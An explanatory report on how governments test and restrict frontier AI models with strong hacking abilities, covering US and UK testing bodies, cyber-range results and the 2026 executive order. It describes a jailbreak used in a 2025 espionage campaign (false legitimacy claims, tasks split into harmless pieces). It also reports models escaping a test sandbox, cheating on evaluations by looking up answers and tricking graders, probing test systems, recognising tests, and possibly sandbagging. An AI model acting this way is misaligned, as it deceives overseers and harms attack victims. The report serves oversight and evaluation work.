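# Government testing and restriction of AI models with strong hacking abilities before release

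## What are cyber-capable AI models, and why do governments want to see them before release?

A cyber-capable AI model is a general-purpose model that can do much of the work of a skilled hacker, for attack or for defence. The strongest are frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of AI ability at the time. Developers don't have to build a model for hacking for it to have these skills, because the models read and write software well, and breaking into computers largely depends on reading software closely. Since 2024, the US government has had agreements with the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models, including before release. Since spring 2026, as the models' hacking abilities have grown, it has extended this testing to more companies and begun asking developers to release the most capable models gradually. In June 2026, a US order led one company to switch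 off two models worldwide.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its owner did not intend. In early 2026, an AI model found one in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. In 1998, OpenBSD's developers had added a feature that let the computer at the other end of an internet connection report which stretches of data had arrived, while OpenBSD kept a list of the gaps. The code checked that the end of a reported stretch was plausible but did not check the start. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that an attacker could therefore report a start so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed. OpenBSD would then delete the only gap on its list, try to attach a new entry to the place where it had been, and crash. A stranger could repeatedly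 crash any OpenBSD machine that answered connections over the internet.

For some 27 years the flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know of and so has not fixed. The malformed message that crashes the machine is an exploit, meaning code or a procedure that makes use of a vulnerability. OpenBSD now has a patch, or corrected code, but a patch protects only the machines whose owners install it, and publishing it gives attackers a hint about where the flaw was. Owners are often slow to install patches. New Zealand's cybersecurity agency, NCSC New Zealand, reports in *Whakataunga 5 Judgement 5* that late patching contributed to a significant proportion of its high-impact incidents over five years, and that in the past year attackers were still targeting a flaw from 2018. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its allies also reported in November 2024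 that attackers had first used most of the 15 vulnerabilities on their list for 2023 as zero-days, up from less than half the year before.

Attackers and defenders start the same way, by finding a bug. Someone who reports a bug has to show that it is real, and the most convincing evidence is something that triggers it. When Carlini and colleagues used the model to search for bugs, its reports came with a demonstration exploit. A defender sends the report to the software's maker and waits for a fix, while an attacker keeps the bug secret and exploits it. Carlini and colleagues, who work at the model's developer, Anthropic, did not train it specifically for attack or defense. Both abilities came from general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which suggests that a developer cannot easily keep the defensive ability and leave out the offensive one.

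Carlini and colleagues compare such models to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs to see what makes it crash. People once worried that fuzzers would help attackers find flaws faster. Fuzzers did help attackers, but they are now a standard part of defence. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to eventually become one too, but concede that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if developers release models carelessly.

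### Safeguards and ways around them

A developer can do more to limit misuse of a closed model than of an open-weight one. Users reach a closed model only through the servers of its developer or a partner, so the developer can monitor their requests, refuse some of them, close accounts or withdraw the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers set during training, and then run or alter the model. The developer cannot take it back, and a user with enough skill can remove its protections.

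Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a released model from helping with harmful requests. Training teaches the model to refuse. A classifier is a separate program that watches the model's inputs and outputs and can block requests the model would have complied with. Two products that Anthropic launched in June 2026 differ in their safeguards. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards against hacking, while Anthropic lifted some of them for Claude Mythos 5, which went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* lists safety classifiers as a feature of Fable 5 only.

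A jailbreak is a way of phrasing or arranging requests that gets past a model's safeguards. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute judged that safeguards appeared to be improving, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. But a month earlier, Anthropic had described a jailbreak used against real victims.

### From the 2025 espionage campaign to Claude Mythos Preview

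In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent. (An agent is a model that works in a loop, choosing its next step and using software tools with little human input.) *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributed the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

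People chose the targets, and Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It mapped the networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote attack code, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a human operator spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the attack. Anthropic wrote in a shorter account that people made perhaps four to six decisions per hacking campaign.

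The operators jailbroke Claude without exceptional technical skill. They claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless to Claude on its own. Only the sustained volume of their activity eventually exposed them. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation, closing accounts as it found them and warning the affected organisations.

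Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that did not work or "discoveries" that were already public, so people had to check everything. The group used mostly standard open-source tools. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites independent analysts who saw the novelty in the orchestration and the volume. It adds that the AI-run campaigns observed so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords.

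So advanced exploit writing had played little part. Within half a year Anthropic had a model that was good at it. Staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, and on 7 April the company announced it as Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Engineers with no security training had asked it overnight for a way to take over a machine remotely and had a complete, working exploit by morning. Instead of releasing the model generally, Anthropic gave access to a limited set of organisations that maintain important software, through Project Glasswing. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that exploit writing was a primary reason for this decision, because the model could turn separate flaws into building blocks and join them into a full attack.

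OpenAI had also withheld GPT-2 at first, an early text generator that turned out to be harmless, so sceptics could reasonably ask whether Mythos Preview was another such case. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, thinks it is not, because the fear over GPT-2 was vague while the fear over Mythos concerned specific, working attacks. The software developer Simon Willison, who was not given access, called the delay a reasonable trade-off. Woodward and Rogoyski are warier of such announcements. They observe that AI companies need enormous sums of capital and have mixed product launches with warnings of danger that might count as spreading "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt". The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and found it stronger than any earlier model but unable to attack well-defended networks reliably, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's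 offensive capabilities and limits*.

Governments were uncomfortable that the decision to hold the model back had been Anthropic's. The company's own safety policy did not require it, according to a footnote in the model's *System Card* (2026). Another developer could have sold an equally capable model to everyone, and The Decoder reported that the AI Security Institute expected comparable models before long. Governments, banks and utilities spent the following month in some alarm, as Gold describes in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*.

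The US government had little early warning of its own about such models. In *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn't Ready*, Bailey (2026) considers the government partly to blame. In March the Defense Secretary had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which made frank conversations about unreleased products harder. In early May a White House adviser suggested that new models should go through a process like the one for new drugs, but the chief of staff had backed away from the idea by that evening.

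### The case for acting before release

One reason to examine a model before release is that some consequences cannot be undone afterward. Once an open-weight model is released, no one can recall the copies. The developer of a closed model can end access, but an exploit already on an attacker's computer keeps working until the victim installs a patch, and a stolen password keeps working until someone changes it. In the 2025 campaign, the intruders seem to have passed lasting access to the networks on to other teams, so closing their Claude accounts would not have removed them from those networks.

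Defenders are also short of time. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99 percent of the vulnerabilities it had found still had no patch. Human experts had to confirm the most serious reports before sending them on, and Anthropic's rules allow it to wait up to 135 days after reporting a flaw before publishing the details. Meanwhile, NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* warns that AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. A few months in which only defenders have the model can therefore be valuable, provided they use that time to get fixes installed.

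A developer earns money from releasing a model, but the losses from an attack can fall on a hospital or a local bank that never bought the product. Developers have reasons to be careful, such as protecting their reputation, but those reasons may not account for all of other people's losses. This is the standard economic argument for public oversight of private risks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares frontier models to lasers and avionics, which governments already monitor because they have both civilian and military uses. Bailey emphasizes knowledge more than control, because a government that learns of a new ability from a press release can only react.

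It is unclear how much a check before release would achieve. Many break-ins exploit software that hasn't been updated and don't require a frontier model. Some danger also arises before a model is released. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had found an unknown vulnerability and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face, while running with reduced safeguards in a test environment OpenAI believed was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that regulators pay too much attention to the terms of public release and too little to how people run and contain these systems. The case for acting early is strongest when a model can do something that no available model can, and it weakens once an equally capable model is free to download.

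### Testing, staged release and restriction

Governments have three tools for dealing with cyber-capable models, and public debate often confuses them. Pre-deployment testing measures a model's abilities and safeguards before customers can use it. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often give government testers versions whose safeguards have been reduced or removed. This lets the testers see what the model could do for someone who bypassed its safeguards. Testing a model does not mean approving it. The UK's AI Security Institute states that its results are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a model as safe.

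In a staged release, a developer first gives the model to a few vetted users, known as trusted partners, and later to wider groups. The developer can do this alone, as Anthropic did in April 2026, or choose the partners together with a government.

A restriction is a legal order that limits who a developer may provide a model to. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

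Written American policy covers only testing and staged release. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive a model, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The same section cannot, by its own terms, be read to authorize compulsory licensing. The Commerce Department's demand that month was based on export controls instead.

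Six public bodies recur in what follows:

- CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, runs unclassified tests under voluntary agreements with developers. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, formed testing partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and became CAISI in June 2025, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* recounts. Its current name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with a presidential order of September 2026 that agencies say "superintelligence" instead of AI, a change that Giella (2026) describes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.
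- The National Security Agency (NSA) both protects government systems and spies on foreign ones. Its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", those whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), notes that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency and not to a civilian regulator.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps defend civilian federal networks and critical infrastructure such as hospitals and utilities.
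- The Office of the National Cyber Director coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. In October 2026 the administration was planning to have three senior CAISI officials report to its head and to the president's science adviser, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export office, administers licences for sensitive goods and technology.
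- The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that tests frontier models and advises government on their risks.

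## How is a model's hacking ability tested, and what have government tests found?

A government that wants to stage or restrict a model's release first needs to know what the model can do. Tests range from written questions to attacks on real software. More realistic tests take longer to build and run, and their results are often harder to compare across models.

### Questions and puzzles

The easiest way to test a model is to ask it hundreds of questions and mark the answers automatically. The score is the share it gets right, which measures knowledge of security, such as how to classify a flaw. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, tested one of Amazon's models this way, and it got more than 85 percent right on two standard question sets. The model struggled with harder practical problems. In one, it identified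 the flaw in a program but never produced a working exploit. A high score is therefore only weak evidence that a model can break into systems, though a low score is mildly reassuring.

The practical problems were capture-the-flag puzzles, a format that comes from human hacking competitions. The model gets a program or server with a weakness and has to find a hidden string of characters, the flag. Marking is easy because the model either returns the flag or doesn't, and the usual score is the share of attempts that succeed. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported results on 70 such tasks. The easiest suit someone with some technical skill but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst, and the hardest usually require deep expertise.

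Models have improved quickly on these puzzles. Their success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9 percent in 2023 to around 50 percent in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on such tasks 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

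But a puzzle usually tests one skill at a time and is built to have a solution. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, adds that puzzles are unrealistic, limited in complexity and poor at representing defenders' monitoring. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, use puzzles mainly to estimate how much a model would help a human hacker, who could hand it single steps of an attack. They use longer and more complex scenarios to test whether a model can attack on its own.

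### Writing exploits

Exploit-writing benchmarks use flaws found in real software. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The most severe outcome is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code on the target. In July 2026 the most capable closed models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and the open-weight model Kimi K3 on none, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. A high score is direct evidence of the ability that led Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview, but the benchmark covers only one piece of software and flaws that were already known.

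Tests that use known flaws have another problem, because the model's training data may include explanations of those flaws. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on one benchmark but 39 percent on a version without historical vulnerabilities. Memorised answers could explain the drop, although the new tasks may also have been harder.

### Simulated company networks

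A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model must reach a goal, such as a protected database. AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. The steps fall into nine milestones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses these milestones to score progress, so a model that stalls halfway still gets partial credit.

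In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that, over eighteen months, the best public models had gone from almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model eighteen months earlier, and a full attempt cost about £65. No public model finished the attack. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that performance fell sharply in reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code, and in operations that required managing several processes at once. The NCSC also found the models noisy and fairly easy to detect.

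A few weeks later, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack in The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI gave each attempt a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was still making progress near the token limit, so AISI expects that it would have done better with a larger budget. It could not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the test showed little about how well it would attack the industrial ones.

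AISI had made the task easier than a real attack. It gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. Nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone had gained access. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

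In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. Developers keep training a model after testers first see it, so results from an early version can be out of date by the time customers get the model.

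AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections and automated protection on its machines. AISI did not build in a route to the goal, so it did not know in advance whether one existed. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

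On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardened cyber range. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI gave them only an objective. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on any earlier range.

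AISI attached many caveats. A mistake in the network's set-up let the models reach internal systems directly, so they skipped an intended stage of the attack. There was no human or AI security team to respond to alarms. AISI had turned off a standard Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest patches. The network was also small and used no cloud services, which AISI called unusual today, according to Help Net Security.

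The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI nevertheless wants people to read the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable in one respect, since a larger budget or more tools could have improved the models' performance. But the set-up mistake made the task easier than AISI had intended, which could have inflated the result. AISI plans to test other companies' models too, so the result does not yet show whether OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic or Google.

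In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, says the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he says the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help.

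### Real systems and human attackers

Testers can also have a model look for flaws in a real system. They then count the flaws that experts confirm, or the targets the model breaks. Irregular, a company that tests models, worked with OpenAI to try GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges that use real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86, while GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra in its "Critical" category. OpenAI says that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

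The AI Security Institute (AISI) tried this on its own research platform. One model found a five-step way for an ordinary user to have reached other users' work and data. The model used less than £150 worth of tokens, and AISI thinks a routine review would probably have missed the problem.

Finding a new flaw in a real system is stronger evidence of hacking ability than solving a puzzle, because a puzzle has to be designed to resemble a real system. A failed search is harder to interpret because nobody knows how many flaws there were to find. Testers therefore can't tell what share of the flaws a model found, and they can only roughly compare searches of different systems.

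Trials with people measure how much a model helps a human attacker. In the cleanest design, people of similar skill try the same tasks with and without the model, and the score is the difference in their success or speed. Krishna and colleagues did something similar with Amazon's model on practice networks from Hack The Box, a security training company. They first let the model work alone, then gave it extra context where it had failed, and finally had people work with it. The model helped marginally with cloud security testing. The researchers judged that it would not materially help a moderately skilled attacker find and exploit new, valuable flaws.

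Such trials are slow, and their results depend on who takes part, since novices and professionals need different help. But they match how people have used models so far, as in the 2025 espionage campaign, which human operators directed. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker, so the Zero Energy result does not cover what may be a common form of misuse.

### Testing ability and testing safeguards

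AISI ran Zero Energy on models with their safeguards switched off. A model that refuses to hack scores zero even if it is skilled, so testing the public version could understate its ability. Woodward and Rogoyski note that when AISI and CAISI compared closed models with Kimi K3, they also disabled the closed models' safeguards, to reduce refusals and measure the most the models could do.

The result therefore applies to an attacker who has bypassed the safeguards or stolen the model, not to an ordinary customer. OpenAI made this point in response to the Zero Energy result, saying that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards against high-risk requests, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

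Testers check safeguards by trying to get harmful help from a version of the model that has them. They can count the share of harmful requests the model refuses, or measure how long experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around the model's safety rules. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology reported in December 2025 that this time rose from minutes to several hours for AISI's experts between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold improvement. The experts could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. Two months later, AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A safeguard score can therefore go out of date when someone invents a better attack, even if the model hasn't changed.

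A government needs to know both how well a model can hack and how well its safeguards work. A weak model is little help to a hacker even without safeguards, but a strong one may be dangerous if someone can bypass its safeguards in an afternoon. If testers find no jailbreak, other people, or the same testers with more time, might still find one.

### Why the number of attempts matters

If a model succeeds in 10 percent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 65 percent.

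A model that solves a task in 10 percent of attempts has about a 65 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. One tester might report the 10 percent average and another might report that the model solved the task, and both would be right. The 65 percent figure matters more to an attacker who can retry freely. At £65 per attempt, the NCSC's figure for its simulation, ten attempts cost £650.

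The calculation can overstate the danger. If the same obstacle stops a model every time, more attempts do little to raise its chance of success. On a real network, a failed attempt may also alert the defenders or lead the model's developer to close the attacker's account.

Luck can also strongly affect a result based on only ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 20 percent would fail all ten in about one case out of nine. Mythos Preview's first result on The Last Ones, three successes in ten attempts, is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Even the rise from three successes to six could be partly chance. The Zero Energy result is firmer, because a model with a true success rate of 75 percent would succeed 12 times out of 12 only about 3 percent of the time.

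### Sources of error

Many testing errors make a model look weaker than it is. A model needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and feeds the results back to it, and a poor scaffold or badly worded instructions can hide an ability. A low token limit can also hide an ability, and a well-funded attacker could exceed the tester's limit. In the puzzles it uses to track progress over time, AISI keeps the scaffold simple and allows only 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of what it allows on its ranges. This makes models from different years comparable but understates what the recent ones can do. AISI has found that raising token limits changes both the measured ability of models and how fast they seem to improve.

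AISI uses these puzzles to estimate a model's time horizon. It estimated 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, meaning the model succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks that would take a human expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted.

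These estimates rest on few tasks. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI has timed experts on just over a third of the whole set, relying on estimates for the rest. Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks on every attempt, even with the token limit. Testers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score too close to the maximum for it to show how much better one is than another. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. AISI takes some reassurance from separate tests by the research non-profit METR, which imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks. Outsiders can't check whether the classified US benchmark has the same problem.

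The Zero Energy test was supposed to be hard enough to tell strong models apart, but the two Astra models already succeed at it every time. It can still identify weaker models. If the next OpenAI model also succeeds every time, the test will only be able to measure improvements in speed and cost.

Other errors make a model look stronger than it is. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched CAISI's old test records and found two kinds of cheating. Some models looked up puzzle answers on the internet, and others tricked the automatic marking, for example by crashing a server instead of exploiting the particular flaw the task specified. Successes that came from cheating appeared in at least 4.8 percent of the records for CAISI's internal benchmark of known vulnerabilities and at least 0.3 percent of those for Cybench, a public set of puzzles.

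AISI found that every model it checked for cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 percent of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. One model tried to get into the systems that ran the test after AISI had accidentally made its task impossible. Asking the models about their cheating afterwards did not help much, since they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI therefore reads the records of its published tests by hand, and as far as it knows, no undetected cheating has inflated those results. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that testers may not have time for this checking if developers release models faster.

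A model might also sandbag, which Liu and colleagues define as deliberately underperforming in a way that hides its true abilities, often to avoid more oversight. To sandbag only in tests, a model would have to recognise when it was being tested, which seems feasible. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent inside one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name, despite countermeasures. AISI has tried ten methods of detecting sandbagging. The possibility of sandbagging is most serious when a model scores low, because a government would probably take that as a reason not to delay the release.

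## How does the US government's voluntary review before release work?

American developers can let the government test a new model before customers get it, but they don't have to. This testing happens either under CAISI's agreements with individual companies or under the newer review in Executive Order 14409, which is for models with strong hacking abilities and gives the NSA the leading role. The order is public, but the framework officials wrote to carry it out is not. Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from anonymous sources.

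### The agreements with CAISI

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic remained in place because they were voluntary.

The Congressional Research Service notes that those 2024 agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests and did not include every frontier developer. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Tom's Hardware concluded that every major American frontier developer was now taking part, although Meta was not among the companies listed.

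According to NIST, the new agreements allow CAISI to test models before and after release, do research with the developers and work in classified settings. Specialists from other agencies can join in through the TRAINS Taskforce. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST describes the improvements that follow from testing as voluntary, so a poor result does not oblige a company to change anything. CAISI's position was also insecure because Congress had not written the centre into law.

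### From a 90-day draft to a 30-day order

The agreements left open which part of the government should lead. Spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed in May over who should evaluate models, and the White House appeared to prefer the spy agencies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026).

A draft order that month would have let developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the text. The scheme was already voluntary in the draft, which had the same clause against mandatory licensing as the final order.

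Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May. Lawfare reports that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some company executives were already on their way to Washington. Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, an adviser on AI, had reportedly told him the day before that companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down, and that a voluntary scheme might become compulsory. Gizmodo mentions another explanation, that not all the companies' chief executives could attend.

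Senior aides then persuaded Trump that the government could not put off a framework forever, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. He signed a revised order on 2 June. The main change was to shorten the window from 90 days to 30. The draft had also told officials to consult the director of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, while the signed order names the Commerce Secretary, acting through that director.

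The leaked draft already included the ban on licensing, although Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) presents it as part of the new version. The administration therefore did not propose a compulsory review in either text.

### The steps in the order

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to design the review. As the text in the Federal Register sets it out, the process has four steps:

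1. Officials develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may not learn how its model scored.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. The NSA's director decides after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials.
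3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it.
4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The stated aims are to promote secure innovation and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

Developers can opt out of most of this process, but perhaps not of having a model labeled "covered." Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, objects that the NSA can apply the label based on a benchmark that the developer can neither see nor contest. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) quotes his complaint and agrees that developers cannot opt out of the assessment. The problem is probably smaller before release than after, because the NSA would struggle to score an unreleased closed model without the developer's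 help. The label also imposes no duties under the order.

### What the 30 days mean

The 30-day window comes before release to trusted partners: the order says "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Several news reports, including WIRED's, instead describe it as 30 days before public release, which makes the whole process sound shorter than it could be.

Suppose a developer plans to give a model to its partners on 1 October. The government's access could start on 1 September. If the partner stage then lasts six weeks, the public gets the model in mid-November, more than ten weeks after the government did. The order sets no minimum or maximum length for the partner stage and has no rule for a developer that wants to skip it and sell to everyone at once.

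Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could offer a week. Sacks called the cut from 90 days a "game changer" because it would let companies comply without delaying their releases. A company may avoid a delay if it runs the government's review alongside its own final tests. But a company with a finished model would lose up to a month of sales, and possibly more if it had not already planned for the partner stage.

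### Confidentiality and the limits of "voluntary"

A developer that takes part gives the government access to one of its most valuable assets. The order makes this access subject to "appropriate" protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, along with limits on use and disclosure and precautions against insiders, but leaves the details to the framework. The Congressional Research Service warns that a collection of sensitive model details and data on cyber threats in federal systems could itself attract attackers. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a developer whose model leaked would need some other basis for a claim, such as a written agreement.

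No test result triggers a delay under Section 3. Even if officials found a model extremely dangerous, the section would only let them try to persuade the developer to wait. The clause against mandatory licensing applies only to Section 3 and does not limit powers under other laws, so the Commerce Department could still use export controls against Anthropic in June.

Developers face no penalty for declining the review. However, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, advise that those who decline may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting federal cybersecurity help or becoming trusted partners for other models. Ropes & Gray adds that voluntary schemes tend to become expected once most of an industry has joined.

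Press reports differ most from the official account on the joint choice of partners. In July, anonymous sources told CNBC that Anthropic and OpenAI would now need government approval for their lists of partners. The approval would run through Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse the government had just launched under the same order to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. A White House official replied that the government does not approve AI releases and that companies take part voluntarily. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* sides with the anonymous sources and calls the arrangement "de facto distribution authority". The order provides for collaboration on the list but does not settle what happens when the government and a company disagree, so it does not fully support either version.

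### The framework of August 2026

The White House has confirmed little beyond the framework's existence. On 3 August an official said that it had been ready by the deadline and that talks with companies about next steps were under way, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August White House staff presented the framework to a group of companies that also included Meta and Nvidia.

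People briefed on those meetings described some of the contents to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model is one that is closed, has state-of-the-art abilities and poses a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define state-of-the-art abilities or national security risk. The classified benchmark may define them, but companies without access to it cannot tell. The order uses a different test, which depends only on hacking ability and does not mention whether a model is closed.

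The same sources said the government would keep the models in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several agencies would carry out the review. "Employees" would have limited access to the models during the 30 days, but it is unclear whose. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes it to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would restrict a company's internal use of an unreleased model, a much bigger concession than lending the government a copy. The phrase could equally describe a security rule for government staff.

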